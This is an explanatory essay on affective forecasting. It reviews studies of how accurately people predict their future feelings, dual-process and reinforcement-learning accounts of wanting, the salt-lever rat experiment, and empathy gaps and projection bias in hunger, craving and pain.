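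The two sides also disagreed about how long a gap must be to count as a delay. In many studies, people answered a few other questions or waited two minutes before rating their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it made no sense to call this a delay, since people were plainly still thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues tested this by re-running the 1998 newspaper-story experiment. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Three other groups read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33. Those who first answered the original study's questions, such as how well written the story was, averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

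The re-run supports the decision to treat short delays separately. It also partly answers the worry about attitudes, since readers rated how they felt rather than what they thought of an event. But it doesn't show that forecasts of the immediate feeling are exactly right. The forecasters still expected to feel 0.59 points worse than the first group felt, and this gap fell short of significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons. The re-run also doesn't fully fit the claim that people accurately predict how they will feel whenever they are thinking of the event. People who answered questions about how well written the story was still had the story in mind, yet they felt much less bad than forecasters had expected. The sharpest feeling seems to depend on attending to the sad part of the story, and it had faded noticeably within minutes.

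Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might explain why people misread the question in these experiments. People who expect an event to affect them strongly may think about it more, and so take a general question to be about the event. Levine and colleagues checked this in their data and found that students who made more extreme forecasts about a low grade were no more likely to misread the general question. They had also repeated the earlier experiment on an accident in space, and found that expecting to think about the accident a lot and misreading the question each made forecasts more extreme. Filling in the diary of daily activities also raised the share of people who read the question correctly from 56% to 68%. The diary may therefore have moderated forecasts in the original experiments partly by clarifying the question, and not only by reminding people of distractions.

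### Strength, frequency and mood

Both sides accepted that people can misjudge how long a feeling will last. The question about general happiness doesn't separate this from how strong the feeling is. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) therefore used separate questions in two large field studies. In the first, 643 students predicted how they would feel two days after getting an exam grade. In the second, 706 people predicted their feelings in the week of the 2016 US presidential election and three weeks later. The researchers asked how strongly people would feel about the event, how often they would feel that way, and how the event would affect their mood, along with the usual general question for comparison. The table gives the average overestimate, in scale points.

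| What people forecast | Exam, two days later | Election, same week | Election, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general (usual question) | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| Strength of feeling about the event | 0.36 | Close to 0 | 0.18 |
| Frequency of that feeling | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Mood | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.76 |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because the election study measured frequency and mood on an 11-point scale and strength on a nine-point one. Each step on the 11-point scale stood for a tenth of the day. So in the week of the election, people overestimated the share of the day they would spend in the relevant mood by about eight percentage points, and three weeks later by about 18. The error in predicting strength hardly changed over those three weeks.

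This is the clearest evidence that people go wrong mainly about how much of their time an event will affect. Clinton voters were right, on average, about how angry they would feel when they thought about Trump's victory, but wrong about how often they would feel angry. Lench and colleagues think the strength of a feeling is easier to predict because it depends on how much the event matters to a person, which tends to stay the same, while its frequency depends on what else is on the person's mind. In the exam study, students who had most overestimated how often they would think about their grade also made larger errors about frequency and mood, and the link with errors about strength was weaker. Three laboratory experiments gave more direct support, showing that changes in how important an event seemed produced errors about strength, and changes in how often people thought about it produced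 errors about frequency.

Students did overestimate how strongly they would feel about their grade. The error was small but statistically reliable, and it was barely smaller than the error for mood. In the election study, the average error for strength was near zero, but individual errors had a standard deviation of 1.78 points on the nine-point scale, so plenty of people missed by one or two points in either direction and their errors cancelled out in the average.

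### Predicting ordinary days

Most of this argument had been about averages rather than relative accuracy, which is how well individuals can tell which of their experiences will be better or worse. Mathieu and Gosling compared relative and absolute accuracy in a 2012 meta-analysis. As Moeck and colleagues summarise it, forecasts tended to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. "Accurate" is a generous word for the average correlation, which Levine and colleagues report as .28 across 16 studies. Suppose an HIV clinic picked out the half of its clients who expected to be most upset by a positive result. With a correlation of .28 and bell-shaped ratings, about 59% of them would turn out to be in the more upset half, compared with 50% if the clinic picked at random. This would help a clinic with many clients somewhat, but it would do little for any one client.

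Elections and exams are also unusual days. Moeck and colleagues tested forecasts of ordinary days in a week-long smartphone study. The 209 participants made one forecast for the whole week at the start, as well as evening forecasts for the next day. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 100, with positive numbers for overestimates.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings from memory | Compared with momentary ratings |
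|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow, positive affect | +2.1 | +3.3 |
| Tomorrow, negative affect | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| Coming week, positive affect | −2.2 | +3.3 |
| Coming week, negative affect | +8.1 | +16.0 |

Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are "reasonably accurate" at everyday forecasting and that their errors are small. This seems fair for the next day's positive affect. It is less convincing for negative affect, because people rarely use most of a 100-point scale. Participants' momentary ratings of negative affect averaged only about 24, so an overestimate of 5.7 points means they expected about a quarter more negative affect the next day than they reported. For the coming week, they expected about two-thirds more. That weekly error is 0.89 standard deviations, roughly the size of the error that Levine and colleagues found for delayed general questions.

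It isn't clear why the weekly forecasts were so much worse than the daily ones. People may imagine a week by thinking of its worst moments, whereas by nine in the evening they have a fair idea of what the next day will be like. Participants also made the weekly forecast in their first survey, before they had any practice with the ratings. Earlier studies of longer forecasts conflict. Two found that people overestimated both their good and bad feelings over the coming week, while Colombo and others found that people underestimated both over two weeks.

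The study's evidence on relative accuracy is more mixed than its conclusion suggests. People who predicted more negative or positive affect than others did experience more of it. When two people's average daily forecasts differed by ten points, their actual feelings differed by about eight or nine. So people can predict quite well how cheerful or gloomy they usually are, but they are much worse at predicting which of their own days will be better. When someone predicted a day ten points better than her usual one, it turned out only 2.5 to 3.1 points better on average, depending on the kind of affect and the rating.

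A slope that low has an odd consequence. If b is the slope, and we set aside any constant tendency to guess too high or too low, then

average squared error = variance of reports + variance of forecasts × (1 − 2b)

where both variances describe how much one person's ratings change from day to day. Someone who ignored what she expected of tomorrow and always predicted her own average would have an average squared error equal to the first term alone. Her daily forecasts improve on that only if b is above 0.5. With the study's figures for positive affect and evening ratings, daily forecasts would typically miss by about 13.6 points, and always predicting the person's average would miss by about 11.5. The forecasts do contain information, but they are too extreme. A woman who expects tomorrow to be ten points better than usual would do better to expect three.

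Participants made better forecasts when they had a particular event in mind. In the second study, in which 69 people made a forecast about an unpleasant event each morning for 14 days, the slopes were 0.48 for negative affect and 0.61 for positive affect, about twice as high as for whole days. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants overestimated their negative affect by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive affect by 0.15. Moeck and colleagues had defined a small error as less than 0.25 points, so both count as small. But these events were mild, with an average negative rating of 1.71, close to the minimum of 1, which left little room for a large error.

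Before rating each event, these people also said whether it had gone as they expected. In 176 of the 703 evening surveys, they answered "not at all". Only 28 of those clearly concerned events that never took place. People can therefore misjudge an ordinary day because they are wrong about what will happen, as well as about how it will feel. In the studies of elections and exam grades, researchers avoided most of this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each outcome.

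### Which emotions people get wrong

Some of the remaining disagreement between studies may arise because they measure different emotions. Patel and Urry reviewed recent work and found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts, sometimes within one study. Danish soldiers expecting combat in Afghanistan overestimated their fear, anxiety and excitement. People overestimated how much regret, guilt and fear they would feel if they caught COVID-19, but in one of the studies their forecasts of anger were about right. In a study by Aitken and others, people felt less nervous and frustrated than they had expected, and more confident and proud.

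People overestimate anxiety and related feelings most consistently. Participants in both of Moeck and colleagues' studies also overestimated their anxiety, and in the study of unpleasant events the error for anxiety was twice that for negative affect as a whole. Their predictions of sadness and disgust in that study were roughly accurate. When predicting the next day, participants overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel but not how relaxed or peaceful.

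The evidence doesn't yet support a general rule that people exaggerate agitated feelings and judge calm ones correctly. Participants in the study of unpleasant events also overestimated boredom, which is hardly an agitated feeling. Patel and Urry found almost no recent studies of calm, pleasant emotions such as contentment, and they warn that their review was too selective to show whether errors differ systematically between emotions. One possible reason for the errors about anxiety is that people forecast their feelings while the event is still uncertain. Someone waiting for a test result is anxious partly because she doesn't know what it will be, and she may not realise that this part of the feeling will end when she finds out.

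### What people predict well and badly

People are good at predicting whether an event will please or upset them, and they know roughly how happy they usually are. As a group, they also predict fairly accurately how strongly they will feel when they think about an election or a grade, although Wilson and Gilbert's figures would put that error at up to half a standard deviation. They are worse at predicting how often the feeling will come back and how much of their time it will take up, and even worse at predicting which ordinary days will be better than others.

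There are exceptions even for strength. Widows and widowers, for example, underestimate how intense their grief will be around the anniversary of the death.

How much these errors matter depends on the decision. Levine and colleagues argue that the strength of a feeling is often the right basis for deciding. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only on the infrequent occasions when they think about it, and their general mood may be much what it was before. That would not justify letting their other children play in traffic. When someone is choosing a concert or dreading the dentist, how the experience feels at the time also matters most.

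A move to another city is different because the woman with the job offer will live with it every day. She can probably trust her sense that thinking of her old friends will hurt. But she is likely to overestimate how many evenings she will spend missing them, and the number of evenings should count for more in her decision.

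## What does the split between fast feeling and slow deliberation explain?

Dual-process theories offer one explanation for why women expected a harassing job interview to make them angry when it actually frightened them. If people forecast by slow deliberation but react through fast, automatic processes, they may mispredict their reactions even when they think carefully.

The terms "fast feeling" and "slow deliberation" each describe both whether a process is automatic and whether it involves emotion. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, treat these as separate questions. Recognising a friend's face is automatic but needn't involve any emotion. Method actors deliberately recall a sad event to feel sad on stage, and people do something similar when they imagine a future event to find out how it will feel.

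### Three versions

Metcalfe and Mischel (1999) based their version of this split on experiments in which young children could have a small treat now or a better one if they waited. They described a slow, reflective, unemotional cool system and a hot system that reacts quickly and impulsively to whatever is in front of a person. Children waited longer when the treats were out of sight, or when they pretended that marshmallows were clouds. Metcalfe and Mischel also proposed that severe stress weakens the cool system and strengthens the hot one, which would leave people least able to reflect when their emotions are strongest.

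Evans and Stanovich (2013), writing about reasoning in general, preferred to speak of two types of process rather than two systems. A Type 1 process runs by itself once something triggers it. A Type 2 process needs working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and lets people think about imagined situations without confusing them with real ones. Type 1 processes are often fast and unconscious, but the definition doesn't require either. By these definitions, imagining life in a new city is a Type 2 process, and the pang of loneliness it sets off is probably Type 1.

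Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, turned the idea into a formal model, building on Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Animal Spirits* (2004). Each option x has two scores. U(x) is how good the option is by the person's broader goals, and M(x) is how strongly her emotions and drives pull her towards it right now. If affect alone decided, she would take the option with the strongest pull, xᴬ. She can choose something else, but resisting the pull takes effort. So she picks the option with the highest value of

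U(x) − h × [M(xᴬ) − M(x)]

The bracket measures how much pull she has to resist, and h is the effort needed to resist each unit of it. Resisting takes more effort when she is stressed, busy with another task, or already low on willpower.

In *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin offered people a choice between chocolate cake, which evoked more intense pleasant feelings, and fruit salad, which people thought of more favourably. When real food was in front of them, more people chose cake while memorising a seven-digit number than while memorising a two-digit one. With photographs, the longer number made little difference. To see how the model could explain this, suppose, with invented numbers, that the cake has U = 4 and M = 8, and the salad has U = 6 and M = 3. If h is 0.2, the salad is worth 6 − 0.2 × (8 − 3) = 5 and the cake is worth 4, so a person takes the salad. If memorising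 the longer number raises h to 0.5, the salad is worth only 3.5, and she takes the cake. The model would also predict the weaker effect with photographs if a picture of cake is less tempting than the cake itself.

Someone who knows she will be tired by dessert may correctly predict that she will give in and choose the cake, so the choice itself isn't a forecasting error. In this model, people make wrong forecasts only if they also misjudge how tempted they will be or how much effort it will take to resist. A conflict between feeling and deliberation can therefore explain why people act against their own judgment, but explaining why they fail to predict it requires the further assumption that they misjudge the temptation or the effort.

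### Reading a forecast off an imagined event

One such assumption is Gilbert and Wilson's idea that people preview a future event by imagining it, then base their forecast on how they feel as they do so. In dual-process terms, a man deliberately imagines next week's colonoscopy, but the slight anxiety on which he bases his forecast comes automatically.

Studies of brain damage are some evidence that imagining and feeling are separate steps. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often struggle to say what they will be doing tomorrow. Patients with damage to one part of it, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, find it hard to predict how pleasant or unpleasant future events will be.

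The man's anxiety while he imagines the procedure depends partly on what he imagines and partly on everything else affecting him at that moment, such as a bad night's sleep. His anxiety on the day will depend on the procedure itself and on whatever else is affecting him then. Gilbert and Wilson conclude that his present feeling is a reliable guide only if the imagined procedure affects him as the real one will and the other influences stay the same. (Two errors could also cancel out, in which case he would be right by luck.)

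People can go wrong at each step. They may imagine the wrong scene, for instance by drawing on an exceptional memory, or leave out details that seem minor. Liberman and Trope asked people to choose between an interesting lecture in an inconvenient place and a boring lecture in a convenient one. People expected to attend the interesting lecture if they thought the lectures were a year away, but the convenient one if they thought they were the next day. The location would matter just as much in a year's time, but people left it out when they imagined a distant event.

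People also tend to imagine only the beginning of an event. In an experiment by Wilson, Centerbar and others, students in a library received a card with a dollar coin attached. Two versions of the card were identical, except that one added the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the gift seem explained. Twenty minutes later, students who got the version with the questions were in a worse mood than those who got the other. Students who only imagined receiving the cards expected the opposite. This supports the idea that pleasure fades faster once people understand its cause, and suggests that forecasters don't imagine far enough ahead to anticipate this.

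Even when people imagine a future event accurately, they may not feel what they will feel when it happens. A woman at her kitchen table can picture an intimidating interviewer in detail and not be afraid of him, because he isn't there.

Finally, people have to turn the faint feeling they get from imagining an event into a prediction. They have to work out how much of the feeling comes from the imagined event and how much from their present mood or hunger. They also have to guess how much stronger the real event will feel. This may help explain why forecasts are often more accurate in relative than in absolute terms. Someone who feels worse imagining surgery than imagining a flu jab will rank them correctly, even if she misjudges how strong both feelings will be.

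People probably don't always predict their feelings by imagining a particular moment. Participants in Moeck and colleagues' smartphone study knew roughly how cheerful they usually were, and they could have used that to predict an average week.

### Stored values and computed values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) gave a more exact version of the split, based on two ways in which a computer program can learn from rewards. In the first, called model-free learning, the program stores a single number for each situation, which estimates how much reward will follow from it. After each experience it adjusts the number by a fraction of the error:

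error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × error

Here r is the reward just received, V is the stored value of a situation, γ (between 0 and 1) reduces the weight of later rewards, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a woman's liking for a restaurant worked this way, with each meal worth 10, nothing following it, and α set to 0.1. The stored value climbs from 0 to 1 after one meal, 1.9 after two and about 8.8 after twenty. Then the chef leaves, and meals are worth only 2. After the first bad meal, the stored value is still 8.1. It contains no information about where the reward came from, so news about the chef can't change it.

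In model-based learning, the program instead computes a value when it is needed, using a model of what leads to what and how good each outcome would be. A woman who used such a model would expect a worse meal as soon as she heard that the chef had gone. But working through many possible futures takes a lot of computation, and the results can be inaccurate. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses both methods, and that the one with less uncertainty controls behaviour. On this account, behaviour would usually depend on computed values in a new situation and on stored values after a lot of practice.

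The difference between stored and computed values resembles the one between fast and slow processes, since a stored value is available at once, but it doesn't match the one between impulse and patience. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) points out that stored values estimate long-run reward just as computed ones do, so choices based on them are in principle no less patient. The two methods also interact. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) found evidence in an experiment with people that computed values can alter stored ones.

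Both methods can predict poorly when the person's body changes. A value stored from meals eaten while hungry will be too high for someone who is full. A model might contain no information about how food tastes in a bodily state the person has never been in. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a cue, such as the smell of cooking, attracts someone depends on the body's present state as well as on past learning.

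### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested how far this dependence goes. They trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound just before a pulse of water three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A lever on the opposite wall appeared with a different sound before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Nothing the rats did changed what they received.

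The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in.

The next day, the levers came out without any salt or sugar water. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers much as before, so they weren't just more excited by everything. More than 80% of them also licked their lips or paws at the salt lever, as rats do at pleasant tastes. Yet every time they had tasted such salty water, they had found it disgusting.

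The researchers gave the rats the salty water again only after this test, and they now reacted to it mostly with signs of pleasure. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats partly lost their attraction to the lever. They hadn't tasted the salty water since the day of the test, so they hadn't relearned that it was unpleasant.

A stored value alone can't explain this, because everything the rats had learned about the lever was bad. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that the pull of a cue combines the learned value with a factor κ for the body's present state. In one version,

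pull = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

where r is the value learned for the outcome that follows the cue. If the state hasn't changed, κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the learned value stands. If r is −3 and the new state makes log κ equal to 5, the pull becomes +2 (leaving aside later rewards). Dayan and Berridge note that this describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. To raise the pull of the salt lever but not of the sugar lever, the brain must have recorded which taste follows which lever. They therefore conclude that the rats computed the new value from a simple model.

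The brain might be able to update values without searching through possible futures. In *Reward Bases*, a 2024 model, the brain stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights them by current need, so values can change as soon as needs do. A model like this with a separate value for salt could in principle reproduce the rats' reversal too.

The result also doesn't fit a simple split between fast feeling and slow thought. The rats reacted immediately, and a bodily need drove the reaction, but it depended on knowing what the lever meant. Dayan and Berridge cite an earlier study in which rats with no neocortex, the outer part of the brain that people rely on for planning, still revalued what they had learned when they lacked salt. So the brain can apparently compute a new value without anything like conscious deliberation.

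Rats' efforts to get salt may lag behind their attraction to cues for it. In some earlier experiments, rats that lacked sodium for the first time didn't work harder for salt until they had tasted it in that state. Daw and colleagues suggest that the rats have access to salt's new value, but that it is too uncertain to override old habits. In other experiments, rats did press more on a lever they associated with salt, so the evidence is mixed.

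If human wanting works the same way, a person in an unfamiliar bodily state, perhaps caused by illness or a new drug, could suddenly want something she has always disliked, and she couldn't have predicted this from memory. But the rats made no forecasts, so the experiment shows only that wanting can change in ways that would be hard to predict from experience. A person also has information that a rat doesn't. Her doctor might tell her that she will crave salt, and she might believe it.

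### Wanting something without liking it

In the salt experiment, wanting and liking changed together, but other research shows that one can change without the other. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes us want rewards but doesn't produce the pleasure of having them. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine in the relevant brain areas still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure at sweet tastes. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson describe addiction as an excessive growth of wanting, in which a person can want a drug more and more without enjoying it any more.

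There is less evidence in people, and it is less direct. Leyton and others gave cocaine users a drink that lowers the body's supply of the raw materials for dopamine. The users then reported less craving for cocaine but as much euphoria from it as before. This fits the distinction, but the study was small, the drink affects other chemicals too, and the users took as much cocaine as they had without the drink.

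Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010) found a similar separation without any drugs. People who had just failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but they were also more likely to trade it away once they got it. Failing to win seems to have made them want the prize more and like it less. Someone who judged how much she would enjoy the prize by how badly she wanted it would have overestimated her enjoyment.

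Researchers can't directly observe how strongly people are drawn to a prize, so they infer it from what people pay, how hard they work or what they say. But after failing to win a prize, a person might pay more for it to make up for the disappointment, without being especially drawn to the prize itself. And when people say how much they want something, they may partly be predicting how much they will like it.

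### Do the features belong together?

Critics of dual-process theories object that mental processes don't divide neatly into two kinds. Keren and Schul (2009) argued that theorists list pairs of opposites, such as fast and slow or emotional and rational, and assume without good evidence that all the items on one side go together. Many of these differences are also matters of degree, since a process can be moderately fast or need a little attention.

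Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) made the objection more specific by considering separately whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable or effortful. These four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, and a theory with two types predicts that nearly all processes fall into two of them. But experienced typists type intentionally and can stop whenever they like, although they give little thought to each key. Melnikoff and Bargh pointed out that researchers had never systematically tested whether the features go together.

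Evans and Stanovich had already answered part of this objection in 2013 by leaving features such as speed and consciousness out of their definition, so the typist example doesn't contradict their theory. In 2018 they joined Pennycook, De Neys and Thompson in a similar reply to Melnikoff and Bargh.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for understanding forecasting. If a process can be Type 1 without being emotional, biased or short-sighted, then we can't infer that a deliberate forecaster will misjudge a reaction just because it is Type 1. A researcher would need separate evidence of the misjudgment.

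De Neys (2023) has since revised the theory, further weakening the contrast. Earlier versions often assumed that intuition supplies a quick wrong answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it. De Neys and others tested this by asking people to answer reasoning problems under time pressure while remembering something else, and then again with as much time as they liked. Most people who gave the right answer the second time had already given it the first time. De Neys therefore proposes that several intuitions compete. If one is much stronger than the others, the person acts on it. If two are about equally strong, she feels uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty is low enough.

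If this is right, the quality of a forecast needn't depend on whether it came from fast feeling or slow deliberation. A woman's immediate sense that she would hate a job might be sound, and an hour of thought might only give her reasons to ignore it. De Neys's evidence comes mostly from logic and probability problems with known answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens when people predict their feelings.

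### Which forecasting errors need two systems?

A single process, without a separate emotional system, could produce most of the errors in the earlier studies. The football fans forgot about their lectures and essays, much as someone budgeting for a holiday might forget the taxi to the airport. Relying on the memory of an unusual event is also a mistake about evidence, as is believing that strangers on a train don't want to talk. Some people misunderstood a question about their general happiness.

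Immune neglect requires people to lack insight into how they cope with bad news, but coping isn't necessarily a fast, emotional process. People who make excuses for a rejection or find merits in a politician they voted against are reasoning, even if they don't notice why they're doing it.

The harassing interview is harder to classify. Wilson and Gilbert's explanation, that the women imagined too simple a situation, requires only one process. On a dual-process explanation, the women would not have felt afraid even if they had pictured the interview accurately. Researchers could test this by showing forecasters a full recording of the interview. If the forecasters still expected anger and little fear, Wilson and Gilbert's explanation would look weaker.

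Wanting a prize more while liking it less requires two separate processes, because a single measure of the prize's value can't rise and fall at once. But the split is between motivation and pleasure, which can both be fast.

The strongest evidence for a split between feeling and deliberation would come from people who know all the relevant facts about a later situation, including that they will be hungry or frightened, and still mispredict what they will do. But a single process could also produce this error if the body's present state always affects how people evaluate what they imagine. To show that there are two processes, researchers would need to find that the same change in a person's body affects her deliberate forecast and her immediate reaction to a cue differently. The experiment in which rats approached the salt lever couldn't show this, because rats can't report what they expect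 to want.

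## Can people predict what they will want in another bodily or emotional state?

People who have just had lunch know they will be hungry again by evening, but they tend to underestimate how much hunger will change what they want. The economist George Loewenstein called this an empathy gap because he likened it to the trouble people have understanding someone else's feelings.

The gap can run in either direction. In a cold-to-hot gap, a calm person underestimates the force of hunger, craving, pain or fear. For example, a man says after a huge dinner that he will skip breakfast, but eats it as usual the next morning. In a hot-to-cold gap, a person in a strong state underestimates how different things will look once it has passed. Very hungry people, for example, order more than they can eat. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) suggests that some marriages fail because the couple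 decided to marry while they were in love and couldn't anticipate life after that feeling had faded.

The museum visitors who underestimated how much a quiz would make them want the answers showed a cold-to-hot gap, but they may never have thought about how strong curiosity can be. Everyone has years of experience with hunger, so it is a harder test of the gap.

### Choosing next week's snack

Read and van Leeuwen asked 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that the researchers would bring them a week later. They could have an apple, a banana, crisps, coated nuts or one of two chocolate bars. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people were hungry. The researchers also told them whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. The table shows how many of the 50 people in each of the four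 groups chose something other than fruit.

| When they chose | Snack to arrive late in the afternoon | Snack to arrive after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the afternoon (hungry) | 78% | 42% |
| After lunch (satisfied) | 56% | 26% |

(One table in the 1998 paper implies 44% where this one has 42%.)

The employees took their future hunger into account, since both rows show more unhealthy choices for the late afternoon. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it was irrelevant to a snack they would eat in a week. If people who chose and ate in the same state show what people in that state really want, then satisfied employees choosing for a hungry hour underestimated the demand for unhealthy snacks by 22 percentage points, and hungry employees choosing for a satisfied hour overestimated it by 16 points. The difference between these two errors could easily be due to chance,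 so the experiment doesn't show that either state is harder to predict from the other.

A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again, this time for a snack they would get immediately. Between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on the group, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits, rather than to an empathy gap. Even people who had been hungry both times switched, and they could have known what they would want from their present appetite.

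The switching makes the hot-to-cold result harder to interpret. Compared with satisfied employees who also chose a week ahead, hungry employees chose too many unhealthy snacks for after lunch. But the switching rates imply that about four-fifths of those who had chosen while hungry took an unhealthy snack when the time came, so their advance choices contained too much fruit compared with what they eventually ate. The experiment also used time of day as a stand-in for hunger, and people are more tired as well as hungrier at five o'clock.

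### A formula for the gap

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the empathy gap into a formula. They argued that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but expect too small a change. The forecast therefore falls between the future taste and the present one. In the simplest version,

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, future state) + α · u(c, present state)

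Here u(c, s) is the benefit a person gets from consuming c in state s, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with an α of 0 predicts her future tastes correctly, and someone with an α of 1 expects them to be the same as her current ones. Any α above 0 is called projection bias.

Suppose a snack is worth 8 to a hungry shopper in the supermarket but will be worth only 2 when she eats it after dinner. If α, the weight she puts on its current value, is 0.4, she expects it to be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. At a price of 3, she buys it and loses 1. A shopper who has just eaten can make the opposite mistake. If the snack is worth 2 to her now and will be worth 8 when she is hungry, the same α leads her to expect 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. At a price of 7, she doesn't buy it and misses a gain of 1.

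With some rearranging, the formula gives a rough measure of the bias in an experiment:

α = (forecast − future value) / (present value − future value)

The table applies this to the snack experiment, the museum quiz and an experiment with coffee mugs by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein. People usually value an object more once they own it. On average, participants who had received a mug wanted $6.37 to sell it, while those without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and was rewarded for accuracy.

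| Forecast | Value in present state | Value in future or other state | Forecast value | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied employees choosing for a hungry hour | 26% | 78% | 56% | 0.42 |
| Hungry employees choosing for a satisfied hour | 78% | 26% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Museum visitors predicting their choice after the quiz | 79% | 40% | 62% | 0.56 |
| Mug owners guessing what buyers would pay | $6.37 | $1.85 | $3.93 | 0.46 |
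| Buyers guessing what mug owners would charge | $1.85 | $6.37 | $4.39 | 0.44 |

These figures are rough estimates, because the share of people who choose crisps isn't a utility and the mug experiment was about other people's prices. But in all five cases, people allowed for only about 45% to 70% of the change in taste.

Loewenstein and colleagues call the simple formula too restrictive for general use. With a single α, someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be equally bad at predicting what she would want in either state. Hungry people would also have to be as bad at imagining fullness as full people are at imagining hunger. The formula also applies only when people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to become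 more irritated.

The formula also doesn't show whether feeling and deliberation are separate systems. A shopper's forecast is much the same whether she underestimates how hungry she will be or how much the hunger will matter.

Loewenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to slow changes, such as getting used to an illness. People who weren't on dialysis guessed that life on it would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson found that exercises meant to broaden people's focus lowered their guesses, taking them further from the patients' ratings. This counts against focalism as the explanation, which would be that healthy people think only about the machine. In some cases, getting people to think carefully about adaptation brought their guesses closer, so underestimating adaptation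 seems to be at least part of the problem for illness.

### Craving, pain and fear

For people addicted to a drug, a cold-to-hot gap could be dangerous. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study by Badger and colleagues of 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. Participants chose between sums of money and an extra dose that they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The choices were real, and participants made some just before a regular dose, when they were craving it, and others just after.

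Participants valued the later dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they had just had a dose. They couldn't tell from their present state how they would feel in five days, because the schedule was fixed. If $60 is roughly what the dose would be worth to them when it came, α must be at least 0.42, and higher if they would value an extra dose at all while satisfied. In another part of the study, craving participants valued an immediate extra dose at $75. An empathy gap can't explain the additional $15, since participants were craving in both cases. They may have wanted relief sooner.

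With only 13 participants, the sums are imprecise, but an earlier study by Giordano and others found a similar gap. Patients asked just after receiving a maintenance dose valued an extra dose to be given a week later about half as highly as patients asked before the maintenance dose.

Neither study compared a forecast with what the same person later wanted. Michael Sayette and colleagues made this comparison with 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). One group was craving a cigarette and a second group wasn't when they predicted how much they would value smoking in a later session, in which they would be craving. A third group attended only a craving session, as a comparison. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, the researchers produced the craving by having smokers go 12 hours without a cigarette and then hold a lit one. They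 measured it by asking for the smallest payment for which the smokers would wait another five minutes to smoke.

*Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (Cancer Research UK, 2008) reports that smokers who weren't craving when they made their predictions asked for more money in the second session than they had expected to. Smokers who were craving didn't underestimate, so the error wasn't just a general difficulty in predicting what they would charge for five minutes of discomfort. All of these smokers had presumably felt cravings many times, but that experience hadn't been enough to correct the predictions they made when they weren't craving.

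Researchers have found similar gaps for pain and fear. In a study by Read and Loewenstein, people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine being lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and so were warm and thirsty, expected thirst to bother them more than those about to exercise did. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* also lists studies of embarrassing public performances, such as miming, and of social pain.

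Nordgren and colleagues (2011) found that people who had just been excluded from a group activity judged social pain to be more severe than those who hadn't been excluded did. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because the participants were judging other people's pain or their own past pain. The results suggest that people underestimate social pain when they aren't feeling it. That would probably distort their forecasts too, but the studies didn't test this.

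### Sexual arousal

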